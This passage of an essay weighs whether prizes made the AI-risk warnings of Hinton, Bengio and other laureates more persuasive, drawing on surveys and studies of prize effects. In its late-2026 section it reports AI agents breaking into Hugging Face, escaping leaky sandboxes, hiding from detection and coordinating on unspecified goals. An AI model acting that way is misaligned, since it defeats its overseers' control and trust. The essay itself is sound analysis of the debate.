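Hopfield was also worried. He told reporters at Princeton by video link that, as a physicist, he found it unnerving that nobody understood the technology well enough to know its limits. He compared it to ice-nine, the fictional crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. His unease was consistent with his research on emergence.

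LeCun disagreed a few days later in *The Wall Street Journal*. He called talk of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." and argued that the systems of the time were less intelligent than a cat. He said that a cat remembers, plans and understands how objects behave, while language models do these things poorly or not at all.

At the Nobel banquet in Stockholm on 10 December, Hinton spoke briefly for the physics laureates, beginning with the benefits of AI. He said the new form of AI was good at modelling human intuition and would provide knowledgeable assistants that could raise productivity in almost every industry. He said this would be a wonderful advance for humanity if people shared the gains equally.

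He then turned to the short-term risks. He said AI had already created divisive echo chambers by offering people content that made them indignant. Authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. Soon people might use it to create terrible new viruses, or weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill or maim. Such weapons had been his main fear in 2017, but now they were one of several risks he listed.

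Hinton ended the speech by warning that people had "no idea whether we can stay in control" of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and that companies chasing short-term profits would not make safety their top priority. He said that such beings were no longer science fiction and called for urgent research on how to keep them from wanting to take control. Later that month he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Nobody can calculate such a figure, and it is best read as a measure of how worried he was.

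Hassabis took a middle position. In Stockholm he agreed that AI needed regulation, but said it was hard to get the rules right for a technology that moved so fast. A few months later he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that his two main worries were that people would use AI for harm and that its makers might lose control of systems as they became more powerful and independent.

### Late 2026

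Hinton now wants to slow AI development down. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He said people could still do a lot to prevent this but were not putting in nearly enough effort. He thinks AI is close to recursive self-improvement, in which each system develops its successor without human help. He was glad that the AI company Anthropic warned about the dangers of its own work, but he was not convinced by its argument that it must carry on in case China gets there first.

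In October he had also answered criticism of his predictions from Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and backed a call for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

Hinton returned to the example of a mother and baby at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The idea is hopeful, but he did not say how to build such an instinct, which took evolution a very long time to produce in mammals.

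Bengio treats events in 2026 as evidence that people are already losing control of AI. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Bengio told AFP that such autonomous action was the central threat (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He said AI might later learn to manipulate people, and eventually might not need them to act in the physical world. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme possibility, but said even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He wanted treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons.

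In his October letter, Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that there were real reasons to stay, including better access to information. If the most careful people leave, the less careful will also have more influence over what the companies build. Bengio answered that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough to matter. He also wrote that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any advanced AI, perhaps including the safer kind that his non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build. By late November, he was worried that society was not ready for what was coming, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

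In the same letter, Bengio named Hassabis among the company heads who had often spoken about the danger but not done enough about it. Unlike the other laureates, Hassabis runs one of the laboratories that would have to slow down.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He considered such failures entirely preventable.

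Bengio describes the same period very differently. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, he wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. A leaky sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it would try to hide. If LeCun is right, better engineering should end these incidents, whereas if Bengio is right, it will only delay them until agents can escape well-designed sandboxes too. Even LeCun's account is worrying, because it means that some of the richest AI companies in the world could not build a secure container.

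LeCun made a broader case about what today's AI can do, saying in Seoul on 12 October that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models to fill this gap. These models learn to predict a simplified description of what will happen next rather than every detail of a scene.

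*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reported that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction at the same event. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no AI with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Engineers made flying safe by investigating crashes, so the comparison is good as long as AI failures are small enough to learn from. Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that nobody would survive.

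LeCun said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. That exception matters because AI systems are themselves software, and much of the research behind them is mathematics. Even a system that doesn't know how to load a dishwasher could have skills in both fields, which it would need for the recursive self-improvement that worries Hinton.

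LeCun also believes that some of the alarm is self-interested. On 22 November he reposted a video of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testifying to the US Senate in July 2023, at a hearing where Bengio also testified. According to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers ever since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in order to outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI when it at first released only a reduced version of GPT-2, because it feared a flood of fake news. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The full version scored 6.91, and a version half its size scored 6.72.

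GPT-2 is a fair example of a warning about harm that mostly didn't happen, but it is much less useful for judging the risks of systems that can break into other companies' computers. A commercial motive can't explain Hinton's warnings, since he left Google before making most of them. LeCun has interests of his own, because AMI Labs is betting that language models are a dead end, and Bengio's LawZero has received about US$216 million from Canada and Germany to make AI safer.

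## Did the prizes make the warnings carry further?

The Nobel Prize brought Hinton a larger audience, at least for a while, but there is much less evidence that it made people believe him.

### What Hinton expected of the Nobel

Shortly before he travelled to Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton said the prize would help when he talked about AI risks because it would "make people take me more seriously". According to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows*, he was flooded with requests from journalists and podcasters. Strangers asked him for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. He was also invited to join Nobel Peace Prize laureates in a webinar on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

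Hinton knows how many people ask to interview him, so his account of the size of his audience is good evidence. But his word is poor evidence that his audience trusted him, because he couldn't see whether listeners changed their minds, and his remark about being taken seriously was a prediction.

Hinton made a similar remark on the day of the announcement, but about a different claim. Nobel Prize Outreach's introduction to its telephone interview with him mentions his hope that people would take his fears more seriously. In the transcript, however, he hopes to be "more credible when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He was talking about language models and disagreeing with linguists of Noam Chomsky's school, who deny that the models understand anything. The two claims are connected, since the interviewer had just suggested that this understanding was part of what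 frightened him. But a model that understands language isn't necessarily dangerous, and one that doesn't could still do harm, such as by breaking into a bank.

People still disagreed about whether AI systems understand after Hinton won the Nobel. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that AI companies were creating new beings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the companies were creating "interactive fiction" and that "Hinton should know better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*).

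### Famous before the Nobel

Hinton's resignation from Google made news around the world in May 2023, seventeen months before the Nobel. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Hassabis and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

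The 2024 Nobel can only have added to attention that Hinton already had. The Turing Award is a more plausible cause of the attention in 2023, because it had helped to make the three winners known as the godfathers of AI. But a senior researcher who left Google to warn about its main technology, five months after the release of ChatGPT, would have interested journalists without any award.

Comparing the laureates gives a rough idea of how much the prizes matter. LeCun has the same Turing and Asturias prizes as Hinton and Bengio, and he argues that the danger is exaggerated. If those prizes make people more inclined to trust the winners, they help his case as well as Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. They may have weakened the warnings, since people who see three equally decorated experts disagree can reasonably conclude that nobody knows how serious the danger is.

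Bengio has no Nobel, but he has had better access to governments than most laureates. In November 2023 the British government chose him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk. About thirty countries backed the report and about a hundred experts worked on it. The government mentioned his Turing Award in its announcement. His appointment is probably the best example of a prize-winner in the field gaining influence with decision-makers, though he was also one of the most cited computer scientists alive and had testified to the US Senate that summer.

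By contrast, journalists seldom ask Hopfield about his unease with AI, though he received half of the physics prize and has said that AI unnerved him. He was 91 and long retired when he won, while Hinton was giving interviews constantly. A Nobel seems to do little to spread the views of a laureate who doesn't want to use it that way.

### Prize titles in letters and headlines

People who publicise the warnings clearly think the titles help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, introduces the two best-known experts giving them as "Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Turing Laureate Yoshua Bengio". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it could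 be safe. The list of signatories mentioned Hinton's Nobel and both men's Turing Awards.

The same institute was citing signatories' prizes before Hinton won his Nobel. In March 2023 it published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it listed Bengio as a Turing Prize winner. Hopfield also signed, but he had not yet won his Nobel, so the institute described him as the inventor of associative neural networks.

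On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (November 2026) reported it under the headline *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, which omits what the signatories won their prizes for. One signatory, Judea Pearl, won both a Turing Award and a Frontiers Award for work on probability and causation. That work gives him no special knowledge of how Anthropic runs its business.

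Journalists writing about Hinton alone often prefer his nickname. Lichtenberg's headline called him the "godfather of AI", and the article mentioned the Nobel further down, partly through Hinton's joke that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, never won the physics prize. Hinton was answering a question about how the two of them compared. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) also used the nickname and mentioned the Nobel only in a photo caption. It reported on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Hinton handed the microphone to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who expects a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano is well known in AI safety but not outside it, so Hinton's fame gave Christiano's warning an audience too.

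Prize titles also compete with other kinds of fame. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed the superintelligence statement, and many headlines about it began with them. Editors also use prize titles when a winner disputes the warnings. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 called LeCun a Turing Award winner in its headline when he accused Anthropic's chief executive of exaggerating the dangers. All of this is evidence of what campaigners and editors expect to work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

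### How long does the attention last?

Ayelet Baram-Tsabari and Elad Segev used Google search data to measure public interest in Nobel laureates. For the prizes of 2004 to 2011, they found that searches fell by half from the day of the announcement to the next, and that interest lasted no longer than a week on average (*The half-life of a “teachable moment”*, 2015). If searches kept halving every day, they would be below 1% of their peak after seven days. News coverage declined more slowly.

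Baram-Tsabari and Segev (2018), in *Global and local "teachable moments"*, repeated the work with science prizes from 2012 to 2016. Searches for a laureate's name stayed above half of their peak for an average of 1.1 weeks. Searches for the discoveries stayed above half for about 37 weeks, but they rose and fell with the academic year, so most of them probably came from students. The researchers also noted that some of the coverage contained little science. After the Israeli chemist Ada Yonath won in 2009, a journalist complained that nobody felt like talking about ribosomes, the subject of her prize.

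After winning the Nobel Prize, Hinton spent much of the first day talking to reporters from his hotel room, and told the BBC that systems more intelligent than people "might eventually take control", according to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. The prize gave millions of people a reason to read about his fears, though probably for only a few days.

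The search studies may not apply well to Hinton. Baram-Tsabari and Segev left out the peace and literature prizes because many of those winners were already public figures, which makes it hard to tell what the prize added. The same is true of Hinton, since the Nobel, a new interview or a new AI model could have prompted a search for his name in 2025.

### Do prizes make people more trusting?

The best evidence that the prizes might have made the warnings carry further comes from an experiment on scientists. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper for a journal. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known colleague at the same university. Each reviewer saw the manuscript with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Among reviewers who had accepted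 the invitation without knowing who the author was, 23% recommended rejection when the paper carried Smith's name, 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried Inoua's.

This is a large difference for the same paper, and the reviewers were experts who could read the whole argument. People hearing a warning about AI on the radio have far less to go on, so a famous name could well sway them more. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the Nobel and how much from the rest of Smith's reputation. He had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua had 42. Smith was also writing about his own subject, whereas Hinton is predicting how a future technology will affect the world.

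Azoulay, Stuart and Wang came closer to isolating the effect of an award in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2012). They studied biologists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a position that brings prestige and a large research budget. To exclude the effect of the money, they looked only at articles the winners had published before the appointment. They paired each with an article by a scientist who had won a lesser, early-career prize. The two articles came from the same journal and year and had been cited at nearly the same rate before the appointment. If citations to the winner's article rose faster afterward, the likely cause was the winner's new status, because the article itself had not changed.

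Across 3,636 such pairs, the effect was small. Articles at least three years old gained no extra citations. Those from the year just before the appointment received about 24 more citations over the next ten years than similar articles by the other scientists, which had 68. The gain was larger for articles whose quality was hard to judge, such as those on new topics, and smaller for scientists who were already eminent.

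These last two findings point in opposite directions for Hinton. His warnings are very hard to judge, which suggests a prize should help them a lot. But before the Nobel he was already about as eminent as a computer scientist can be, so the prize had less to add. The Turing Award might have mattered more if he had been warning about loss of control when he won it.

Prizes may also affect what other scientists work on. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes, including the Turing Award, to 11,539 topics that the winners had worked on. They compared each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the topics linked to prizes had 40% more papers and 33% more citations a year than the others. Jin and colleagues do not treat this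 as proof that the prizes caused the growth, since juries may be good at choosing topics that are about to grow quickly.

If the prizes did bring Hinton's warnings a wider audience, they would also have attracted researchers to the technology he worries about, which is awkward for him. He is best known for his work on neural networks and backpropagation, and he has published little on AI safety.

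### Whom does the public believe about AI?

In autumn 2025 Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted, so the laureates, as academics, start from a fairly good position with or without prizes. But one in five people trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

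Trust in AI scientists as a group did not improve after the Nobels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and that these views had not improved significantly between 2024 and 2025. The main reason for the negative views was a belief that AI research has unintended consequences. Hinton has been saying much the same since 2023, so a poor opinion of AI scientists could mean that people believe him.

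*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Hinton is using whatever help his Nobel gives him to warn about existential risk, which was the hardest of the risks tested to interest people in.

The other study compared kinds of evidence. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played focus groups of American conservatives and liberals messages that said to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that this was far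 more persuasive. Other parts of the script changed too, and the firm gave no figures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Musk, Altman and Amodei also sell AI, which may make their warnings look like advertising. A warning from a retired professor with a Nobel might do better with conservatives, but Engagious did not test one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a prize on whether people believe a warning about AI. Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing the same warning to several thousand people chosen at random. They would describe Hinton to some as a computer scientist and to others as a computer scientist who won the Nobel Prize. Any difference in belief would come from mentioning the prize. Two more groups could read LeCun's reply, with only one group told about his Turing Award.

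### Is a prize-winner a good forecaster?

Whether people should find a laureate more convincing is a separate question. Hinton won his prizes for research, most of it done decades ago. Inventing a way to train networks does not require skill at predicting what companies, governments and future machines will do.

Hinton made two forecasts at the time of his Frontiers Award that are now old enough to test. In the BBVA Foundation's announcement, he bet that family cars would be autonomous within five to ten years. The ten years end in January 2027, and he will almost certainly lose the bet.

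Hinton was closer to the truth about the technology. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 rides a week. He had also predicted that driverless cars would be much safer than ordinary ones. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This supports his prediction, though Waymo has an interest in the result.

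Hinton's other forecast, made to BBVA, was that computers would "pretty soon" be better than radiologists at reading CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. This is harder to score because it has no date. He had been more precise at a conference in Toronto in late 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or possibly ten.

By 2026 software could match or beat radiologists at some kinds of image reading. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who did not, with 44% fewer readings. The trial did not test AI by itself. Hospitals still want radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis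 of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

That is a fair description of both forecasts. He foresaw what the technology would be able to do, but underestimated how long regulators, insurers, hospitals and buyers would take to rely on it. The mistake doesn't mean that his current warnings are also too early, since he used to expect general intelligence much later than he does now. Two forecasts are also a very small sample. Someone who is right 70% of the time will get two unrelated forecasts wrong about one time in eleven.

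Just after the physics prize, someone on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("X-risk" means existential risk.) One commenter answered that his concern is evidence that worrying "isn't silly", which is a weaker claim than that worrying is correct. The commenter argued that the fear is hard to dismiss as ignorance or salesmanship when it comes from someone who clearly understands the technology and has no obvious stake in alarming people. Another participant recalled Hinton saying that he made media appearances partly because he liked seeing himself on television, which is only a small stake in alarming people.

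This is a good reply to people who refuse to listen. It is much less useful to someone already weighing the arguments, because that person has to take LeCun into account too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that a leading expert would voice alarm 60% of the time if it were serious and 30% of the time if it were not. Hearing Hinton's alarm doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the listener's estimate to about 18%. LeCun's lack of alarm multiplies the odds by 40/70, which lowers the estimate to about 11%. Hinton's Nobel should change this result only if Nobel laureates are better than Turing Award winners at telling real dangers from imaginary ones, and nobody has shown that they are.
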